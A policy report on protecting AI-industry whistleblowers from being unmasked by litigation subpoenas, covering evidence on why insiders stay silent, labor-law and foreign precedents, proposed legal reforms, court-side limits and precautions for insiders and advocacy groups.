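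AI researchers might fare better than the average whistleblower in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos. The losses in that study fell mostly on rank-and-file staff, while middle and senior managers did not seem to suffer substantial losses. Some named signers of the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter have also done well. According to AIWI, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Signing did not end everyone's career in the industry, but a researcher deciding whether to speak has to consider the worst outcome as well as the usual one.

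Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory firing improved workplace safety only where employers faced strong enough penalties. They measured safety rather than the number of reports, but their result is a reason to doubt that SB 53's $10,000 fines will reassure many insiders.

People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes an interview study which found that AI and software engineers often recognize ethical risks but lack the authority, incentives and support to act on them. About half the employees in Leonelli's survey thought regulators were unwilling or unable to act against companies. Keeping names secret would not persuade someone to report a concern if they believe the report will achieve nothing.

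### Insiders who kept speaking in 2026

Several insiders spoke publicly in the year after OpenAI's subpoenas became known. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He gave up his equity when he left, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly echoed his warning.

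On October 5 Coxon testified before the New York City Council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in human extinction. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that other former employees at the hearing described a reckless culture at the leading companies. The hearing took place days after news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also criticized the company's culture in an essay.

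The subpoenas did not silence AI insiders as a group. But Coxon and the others used their own names, so a subpoena could not have unmasked them. Coxon's central warning was also a judgment about where AI is heading, which he could give without revealing what happened in a particular meeting. The engineer's account of the shortened safety tests carries more legal risk because it consists of internal facts that a confidentiality agreement may cover. Some insiders might go public because private conversations no longer seem safe. In that case, the subpoenas would have led more people to speak publicly while discouraging them from confiding in intermediaries.

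Hubinger and Marks also took less risk than an employee who contradicts management. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that AI development needed to slow down, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

Counting the insiders who speak can be misleading, because the number depends on how many are worried as well as on how many of them dare to talk. Suppose 100 insiders have a serious concern one year and 10 speak. The next year, a series of accidents raises the number with a concern to 300, while fear of exposure cuts the share who speak from 10% to 5%. The public now hears from 15 people instead of 10 and may conclude that insiders have become bolder, although the number who stay silent has risen from 90 to 285. The actual number of worried insiders may well have grown in 2026, given the Hugging Face attack and the July letter calling for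 a slowdown.

The speakers may also differ from the people who stay silent, perhaps by having more savings, better job prospects or less to fear from a former employer. Among the OpenAI signers of the *Right to Warn* letter, all four current employees withheld their names, but only two of the seven former employees did. This is weak evidence because it covers only eleven people, but it fits the idea that people with more to lose are more careful to avoid exposure.

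Studies of well-known whistleblowers have the same problem. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers and acknowledge that the sample contains only people who came forward successfully. Only 13% reported anonymously. They think the share is probably higher among whistleblowers in general, because cases with a known person make better news stories. More than 40% worried about retaliation, but everyone in the sample reported anyway, so the study can't be used to estimate how many others the same fear stopped.

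AIWI found that some company-level change followed in all six of its cases involving named AI whistleblowers. It cautions that its findings apply only to cases where the whistleblower's identity is known. Insiders who spoke up without effect, or whose managers talked them out of speaking up, would be unlikely to appear in such a collection.

Before the New York hearing, Council Speaker Julie Menin invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). People who watched the hearing could count those who testified, but not those who approached the council in confidence or those who considered coming forward and decided not to.

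### How to test whether subpoenas add to the fear

No public data show how often AI insiders contact support groups, how many have heard of OpenAI's subpoenas, or whether anyone stopped talking to a group that received one. The subpoenas themselves would be hard to count, because lawyers can issue them without asking a judge. AIWI's count of 30 cases involving unnamed insiders covers months before and after the subpoenas became widely known. A monthly breakdown would help, but with so few cases it could reveal only a very large change.

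Support groups could get better evidence by comparing how many AI insiders contacted them before and after October 10, 2025, when Nathan Calvin's account of his subpoena spread on X. Heese and Leonelli used a similar approach to study press releases by the US workplace safety regulator. The regulator issued a release only when a company's penalty exceeded a set threshold, so they could compare places with a release to places where the penalty fell below it. After a release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%. The effect appeared only when the news media covered the release, and it faded after about six months. The paper is preliminary, but it suggests that news can change how many people report, and news of a subpoena might reduce the number.

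That study covered 554 press releases over two decades, while the subpoenas became public only once. If support groups together heard from 30 AI insiders in the three months before October 10, the number would have to fall to about 15 in the next three months before researchers could confidently rule out chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% fall, researchers would need about 650 contacts in the first period, probably far more than these groups receive.

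Other events could also have changed the number of contacts. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, which gave people less reason to contact groups that had campaigned against it. The EU's AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. Researchers could exclude some of these events by studying only the few weeks after October 10, but they would have even fewer contacts to count.

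A better test would compare contacts with nonprofits to contacts with whistleblower lawyers. Most of these other events should affect both, but a subpoena is much more likely to expose a conversation with a nonprofit, because attorney-client privilege protects requests for legal advice. If insiders had become afraid of discovery in particular, contacts with nonprofits should have fallen relative to contacts with lawyers, most of all among OpenAI staff. The total number of contacts might not fall, since some people would call a lawyer instead. Researchers would also need to separate insiders who shared a concern from those who only asked whether it was safe to talk, because publicity about subpoenas could prompt more of these questions.

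So that the study doesn't put sources at risk, each group should give researchers only monthly totals and combine months in which very few people called. A spreadsheet listing the date of each contact and the person's employer would be as useful to a company's lawyers as the privilege log was in the engineer's case.

Researchers could also ask AI employees how willing they would be to confide in a fictional watchdog group, after telling a randomly chosen half that a company had recently subpoenaed the group's messages. Any difference between the halves beyond chance would be due to the subpoena. This experiment would isolate the subpoena's effect far better than counting real contacts, although people don't always do what they say they would.

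Neither study would fully measure the effect on intermediaries. Insurers' refusal to cover Tyler Johnston after his dispute with OpenAI could make groups like his less willing to take on confidential sources. Insiders may then have fewer people to turn to, even if they have never heard of the subpoenas.

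## Changes in law and practice that would close the gaps

The quickest remedy is for judges to protect confidential sources by limiting the subpoenas a company sends to its critics, which requires no new law. A federal ban on using lawsuits to identify people who report AI dangers would do more, but Congress would have to pass it. State laws can help in state courts, but federal courts follow their own rules of procedure even where state law would protect sources more.

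### A test that can make the question itself illegal

In 1998 Maria Perez, a worker at the clothing company Guess?, was seeking workers' compensation for hand and shoulder injuries. At her deposition, a lawyer for the company's insurer learned that she spent a couple of hours a week at her union's hall and asked which coworkers went to meetings there. She gave six first names. The lawyer later said he wanted witnesses who might have seen her get hurt at the hall or do things that didn't fit her injuries.

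The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ruled 2–1 that the company had broken federal labor law by asking for the names. Under the NLRB's *Guess?, Inc* (2003), an employer's deposition question about union activity must meet three conditions:

1. The question is relevant to the lawsuit.
2. It has no illegal objective.
3. The employer's need for the answer outweighs the employees' interest in keeping their union activity confidential.

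The board assumed that the lawyer's questions met the first two conditions and found that they failed the third. The lawyer had not limited his questions to the period of Perez's injuries or asked whether anyone had seen what she did at the hall. He had also asked only about the company's own employees, although anyone there could have been a witness.

Suppose the AI company in the main example asks the advocacy group for all its messages with former employees, because it suspects that the investor has been paying critics through them. That suspicion might make the request relevant, and its objective is legal unless some law forbids looking for sources. But the company would probably fail the third condition for the same reasons that Guess? did. Its request isn't limited to messages about money, and it singles out people who know the company's secrets, although the investor could have sent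 money through anyone. Payment records would be better evidence. The company would have a stronger case if the investor's lawsuit came to rely on the engineer's account of the safety tests.

The board held that Perez's lawyer did not waive her coworkers' rights by not objecting to the questions, because he represented only her. Under a similar rule for AI insiders, the engineer would keep protection even if an overwhelmed group missed its deadline to object.

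Existing labor law would rarely help AI insiders. It protects employees who act together over their working conditions, which might include researchers who organize against a non-disparagement agreement. It probably doesn't protect a former engineer who warns the public about a model, so lawmakers would have to extend that protection to safety reports.

A judge should apply any protection against unmasking before documents change hands. In *Chemtrade West US LLC* (2024), the NLRB reviewed a July 2021 deposition in which a chemical company's lawyer questioned an employee about his discussions with his union and coworkers. The board found some of the questions illegal, but its ruling came 33 months after the deposition, when the underlying wage lawsuit had ended. It ordered the company not to do this again and to post a notice for 60 days, but the company already had the answers.

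A new law should also state whether a company breaks it by making a request that fails the test. Appeals courts disagree about this in labor cases. In *United Nurses Ass'ns of Cal. v. NLRB* (2017), the Ninth Circuit agreed with the NLRB that a hospital had broken the law by subpoenaing nurses' communications with their union, and added that the board did not have to weigh the hospital's need for them. In *Starbucks Corp. v. NLRB* (2026), the Fifth Circuit threw out a similar finding against Starbucks. It reasoned that balancing need against confidentiality shows whether someone may withhold information, but not whether the employer's request was coercive. The court did not mention *Guess?*, but its reasoning makes that decision easier to attack.

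Companies will object that such a test would let their opponents hide evidence. If the investor had run a secret campaign through former employees, their messages might be the only proof. The NLRB dealt with a similar objection in National Telephone Directory (1995), when an employer wanted the names of people at union meetings to cross-examine a witness. The board refused, but said it could give less weight to testimony the employer couldn't fully test. That is fair when the other side relies on a secret source, but it doesn't help a company that needs the messages to prove its own claim. In that case, a judge should read them privately before deciding.

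### A ban on trying to identify a source

Japan's *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004), in Japanese Law Translation's version, forbids a company to demand a whistleblower's identity, or do anything else to discover it, without justifiable grounds (Article 11-3). The ban is part of amendments with an effective date of December 1, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan 2026 guidelines update for Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). The law sets no specific penalty for a search, whereas a company that fires a whistleblower can be fined up to 30 million yen. A company that had served a subpoena to identify a whistleblower would also argue that its lawsuit gave it justifiable grounds.

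An American clause could deal with lawsuits directly. It might read:

> No person may try to identify someone they know or suspect has reported a danger from AI to a public authority, a lawyer or an intermediary. In a civil case, no party may obtain information likely to identify such a person unless a court finds that a claim or defense depends on that information and that no other evidence would suffice.

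The first sentence covers more than the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers, because it includes people who confided in an advocacy group and does not depend on a securities violation. It would apply to conduct like the search for the letter writer at Barclays. The word "suspect" matters because a company may be wrong about who reported it, or about whether anyone did.

The second sentence applies whatever the company's motive. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics, and nobody has proved otherwise, so a ban only on deliberate searches for sources might not have affected its subpoenas. Under the second sentence, a judge would ask only whether the documents could identify a source and whether the case depended on them, so the company could still get essential evidence.

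A broad ban on trying to identify whistleblowers could hinder real leak investigations. A company that believes someone has copied its model weights has to find out who did it, and the thief might claim to be a whistleblower. Lawmakers could adopt Japan's exception for justifiable grounds, but a company could justify almost any search by alleging a leak. A safer law would exempt investigations of stolen weights or source code and forbid the company to use what it learns for anything else.

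California could add the clause to SB 53 and state that the litigation privilege is no defense to it. The clause would cover searches inside California companies and subpoenas in state courts. But it could not control subpoenas in federal lawsuits such as Musk's, because federal rules govern those.

A company could also argue that the clause violates its First Amendment right to petition the courts. The clause would leave the company free to sue and to defend itself, but the argument would have some force if the company faced penalties for serving a subpoena. A federal law would again be stronger. In the nurses' case, the Ninth Circuit held that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine did not protect subpoenas whose objective was illegal under federal law. That decision also relied on employees' right to associate freely, so courts might not extend it to whistleblowers.

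The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Enhancing Whistleblower Protections) Act 2019* (2019) protects the identity of anyone who has made a protected report. Nobody has to give a court a document that is likely to identify the whistleblower, unless the court needs it to enforce the whistleblower law or considers it necessary "in the interests of justice". Because the rule covers "any other person", it should also protect a copy of such a document held by an advocacy group, if the whistleblower has also reported to a regulator. The American informer privilege does not protect such copies. An American version of the rule would need to cover disclosure to the parties as well as to the court, since American subpoenas usually send documents directly to the other side's lawyers.

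### Former staff, contractors and conversations with intermediaries

These bans protect only the people and conversations the law covers. SB 53 does not mention former employees, leaves out contractors, and does not protect messages to advocacy groups. Lawmakers could fix the first two problems with a few words, as the federal AI whistleblower bill would. Australia's law goes further, covering current and former suppliers, their employees, and the relatives of all these people. Japan's law covers freelancers and people who left their jobs within the past year.

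Deciding which outside recipients to include is harder. A company can expect a regulator to guard its trade secrets but can't be sure a three-person nonprofit will. Some insiders will also be mistaken, and a public accusation can do damage before anyone has checked it.

Both countries address these concerns by setting conditions. In Australia, an insider can go to a journalist or a member of parliament if they have already reported to a regulator, waited 90 days and seen no sign of action. They must also warn the regulator in writing and disclose no more than necessary. The waiting period doesn't apply when someone's health or safety is in imminent danger. Japan lets an insider go to anyone who needs to know in order to prevent the harm, except people likely to damage the company's competitive position. The insider must have reasonable grounds and meet one of several further conditions, such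 as having waited 20 days for the company to respond to a written report, or reasonably believing that the company would reveal who made an internal report.

The engineer in the example might still not qualify under such laws. Australia's definition of a journalist does not include an advocacy group's staff, and the engineer did not go to a regulator first. Japan's law might cover reports to the group, but it would protect the engineer only if cutting the tests short broke one of the laws it lists.

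An American law could protect a confidential report to an intermediary if the intermediary passes it on to a regulator, or if a regulator has had the report for 90 days without acting. This would cover groups that help insiders report, but not a group that used the material only for a campaign. It would also give companies some assurance that officials see the evidence before the public does.

Better official channels would reduce the need for intermediaries. Bullock and Arnold recommended a secure government hotline or office for AI reports, with procedures for sharing and acting on them. They argued that companies would benefit too, because the government would handle their secrets properly.

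### What judges can do without a new law

A judge can limit discovery without waiting for a request. In a case like Musk's, the judge could require the parties to get permission before subpoenaing any outside group for its communications about the parties. The rulemakers dropped a similar general requirement in 1946 as too burdensome, but a rule limited to subpoenas of critics would add little work. OpenAI, for example, could have covered all seven nonprofits in a single motion.

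The judge could then let the company ask about funding and coordination first. In the example, the group would have to produce records of payments from the investor and any messages with the investor's representatives. The company could ask for more only if those documents suggested a connection. Even Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer whom OpenAI subpoenaed, wrote that if OpenAI had asked only about funders and communications with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith", according to thezvi.

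The company could reply that a secret backer would not give money under their own name. A neutral reviewer, such as a retired judge, could check for this by comparing the group's donors and correspondents with the company's list of people and firms it suspects of acting for the investor. The reviewer would tell the company only which names matched.

The NLRB ordered a private inspection in a dispute over whether two people could vote in a union election, and thought the inspection would respect both the employer's right to a fair hearing and employees' confidentiality. But in the nurses' case, it rejected the hospital's offer of private inspection because "the harm is in the very request itself". A reviewer can keep a name from the company, but people may still hesitate to talk if they know a stranger could read their messages.

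The source also needs to be told about the subpoena. California already requires this for some records, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1574* (2012). A litigant who subpoenas a person's records from a bank, doctor or lawyer must normally send that person a copy at least ten days before the records are due and at least five days before serving whoever holds them. If the person is not a party to the lawsuit, a written objection stops production until a judge orders it or everyone agrees. A similar rule applies to employment records, including those held by unions.

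Advocacy groups are not on the list. Adding them would not be enough, because the company can't notify a source whose name it doesn't know. The group would also have to forward the notice, and the source could then object through a lawyer or under a pseudonym.

People can't object to a demand they don't know about. Daily Journal's *EFF asks California, New York to probe Google over subpoena notifications* describes a complaint that a Google user could have defeated a flawed government subpoena if he had received notice. Companies may worry that a warning would give a source time to destroy evidence, but the group would still have its own copies. SB 957, a 2026 California bill, would give people 30 days to respond to certain subpoenas, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. But it concerns customs and immigration officials' demands to social media companies, so it would not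 help a source in a civil lawsuit.

Finally, the judge could make the company pay the group's costs as they arise. In the earlier example, the group paid a lawyer $40,000 to read its 6,000 messages. A company that had to pay that bill in advance might decide that payment records were enough.

These limits do not stop the company from defending itself, though it may have to wait longer and pay more for evidence. The main weakness is that each judge can decide differently, and many will not think of these limits unless a lawyer asks for them.

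### Who pays for a fight over a subpoena

Under section 1987.1 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, judges can cancel or limit a subpoena, including one that unreasonably invades someone's privacy (Thurman Arnold, *Code of Civil Procedure Section 1987.1*). The group could file a motion asking for this as the subpoena's recipient. The engineer's right to file one is less clear. The section allows motions from people whose identifying information a litigant seeks in connection with a lawsuit "involving that person's exercise of free speech rights" (Public.Law, *CA Civ Proc Code Section 1987.1*), but the investor's lawsuit is about something else.

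According to FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure § 1987.2*, a judge may order one side to pay legal fees if it made or opposed the motion in bad faith or without substantial justification, or if the subpoena was oppressive. The judge must award fees only if the subpoena seeks an online speaker's identity from an internet company, for use in a lawsuit outside California that arose from what the speaker said online. The speaker must also win the motion, and the other side must have failed to show even a basic case. The engineer sent private messages to an advocacy group, which isn't an internet company, so the mandatory rule would not apply.

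Even people the rule was written for can fail to recover their fees. The law firm Severson describes a man who sought his fees after a litigant dropped a subpoena for his identity. The court refused, partly because the litigant had dropped it after settling the underlying dispute, so the man had not won his motion. A person who challenges a subpoena may also have to pay the other side's fees. In *Evilsizor v. Sweeney*, available on Justia, a father filed a motion against a subpoena in his daughter's divorce that covered his financial information. Her husband agreed to leave that information out, but the father was slow to withdraw his motion and had to pay part of the husband's legal fees.

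California could require a company to pay the legal costs of the group it subpoenaed whenever a judge finds that the subpoena would have exposed a confidential source without good reason, even if the company withdrew it before the ruling. The group would pay the company's costs only if the group had acted unreasonably. Australia has a similar rule for whistleblowers who sue for compensation. Companies would say that this punishes them for using the courts, but they would owe nothing for a well-targeted request and could avoid most of the costs of a bad one by narrowing it as soon as the group objected.

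Another California law offers a model for the engineer's right to object. It lets any "aggrieved person" ask a judge to cancel a subpoena connected to "abusive litigation" on the ground that it conflicts with the state's public policy, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code § 1798.304*. Legislators could give people who report AI dangers the same right.

Anti-SLAPP laws are of limited use here. California's applies only to claims, and a subpoena to a nonparty is not a claim. The law is also weaker in federal court. In Metabolife v. Wornick (2001), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the law's limits on discovery where they conflicted with the federal rules. In La Liberte v. Reid (2020), the Second Circuit refused to apply California's procedure for striking claims at all.

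The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024 and gave member states until May 2026 to put it into national law. In cross-border civil cases, courts must be able to dismiss clearly unfounded claims against people who speak on matters of public interest, and to make those who bring abusive cases pay the costs. People living in the EU can also seek compensation there for abusive lawsuits brought against them outside the EU. But the directive protects those who are sued, so a European nonprofit that only received an American subpoena would have trouble using it.

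No legislature appears to have passed a law in response to OpenAI's subpoenas. A federal fee rule would have the widest reach, but amendments to the federal rules usually take about three years.

### What insiders and intermediaries can do beforehand

An insider should talk to a lawyer, using a personal device and account, before talking to anyone else outside the company. Attorney-client privilege will cover a request for legal advice but not messages the insider has already sent to an advocacy group. The lawyer can also explain what the confidentiality agreement allows and which offices can receive a protected report.

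Insiders who talk to a nonprofit can also report to an official body, which can bring legal protection that the conversation does not. They should report while still employed, because SB 53 may not cover former staff, and before the company learns of the conversation, because it is hard to prove that a company punished someone for a report they had not yet made. But an official report creates another record, which the agency may share.

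The group can also prepare by not recording names it doesn't need and by keeping its donor records separate from its research files, so that it can produce one set without the other. It should tell sources that it may receive a subpoena and can't promise to defeat it, and it can agree with each source on how to reach them or their lawyer if one arrives.

A group that keeps too little information to know who its source is may publish something false, and it will have trouble defending the story later. To address this, a lawyer could confirm that the source worked at the company and attended the meeting they described, and keep the proof in the lawyer's own files.

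All of this has to happen before a dispute is foreseeable. Under American law, a person who reasonably expects to be in a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, even before anyone files it. A nonparty generally has no duty to keep records for someone else's case until it receives a subpoena. From then on, it must keep everything the subpoena covers, including messages it plans to withhold. Destroying any of this material could lead to contempt of court and, in some cases, criminal charges.

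Suppose the group has always deleted chat messages after 60 days. If the engineer's messages disappear on that schedule and the subpoena arrives a year later, the group has probably done nothing wrong. Section 1987.2 generally protects a subpoena recipient from penalties when a computer system deletes data in routine, good-faith operation. But the section does not change the duty to preserve evidence, so if the company threatens to sue the group over its campaign report, the group must turn off automatic deletion for anything relevant. If a group that had no such limit adopts one the day after a threat, a judge may conclude that it was trying to destroy evidence.

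The group can preserve a message without handing it over. It can move the message to an encrypted archive that only its lawyer can open, while it argues in court that the company should never see it.

### Which changes to make first

The table ranks the remedies by how much they would reduce unmasking through lawsuits and how easy they would be to adopt. It combines the labor board's test and the ban on identifying sources into one federal law, because the ban needs a test for deciding when a company may obtain the evidence.

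| Rank | Remedy | Effect on unmasking | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Court limits on subpoenas to critics | Large, in cases where a judge adopts them | High, because judges already have the power |
| 2 | Precautions by insiders and intermediaries | Moderate, and none for people who have already spoken | High, though small groups may need free legal help |
| 3 | Federal ban on identifying sources, with a test of need | Largest, because it could apply in every court | Low for now, because Congress would have to act |
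| 4 | State rules on notice and legal fees | Moderate, but only in state courts | Medium, because California could amend existing sections |
| 5 | Wider coverage in whistleblower laws | Small by itself | Medium, because companies will resist adding outside recipients |

The federal ban would come first if feasibility did not matter. Congress could add it to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has no rule against impeding reports. The bill would also need to protect reports made through intermediaries, or the ban would not cover the engineer.

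Wider coverage ranks last only because the table measures protection against unmasking. For an insider the company has already identified, it would be the most important change on the list, because it determines whether the company can legally punish them.
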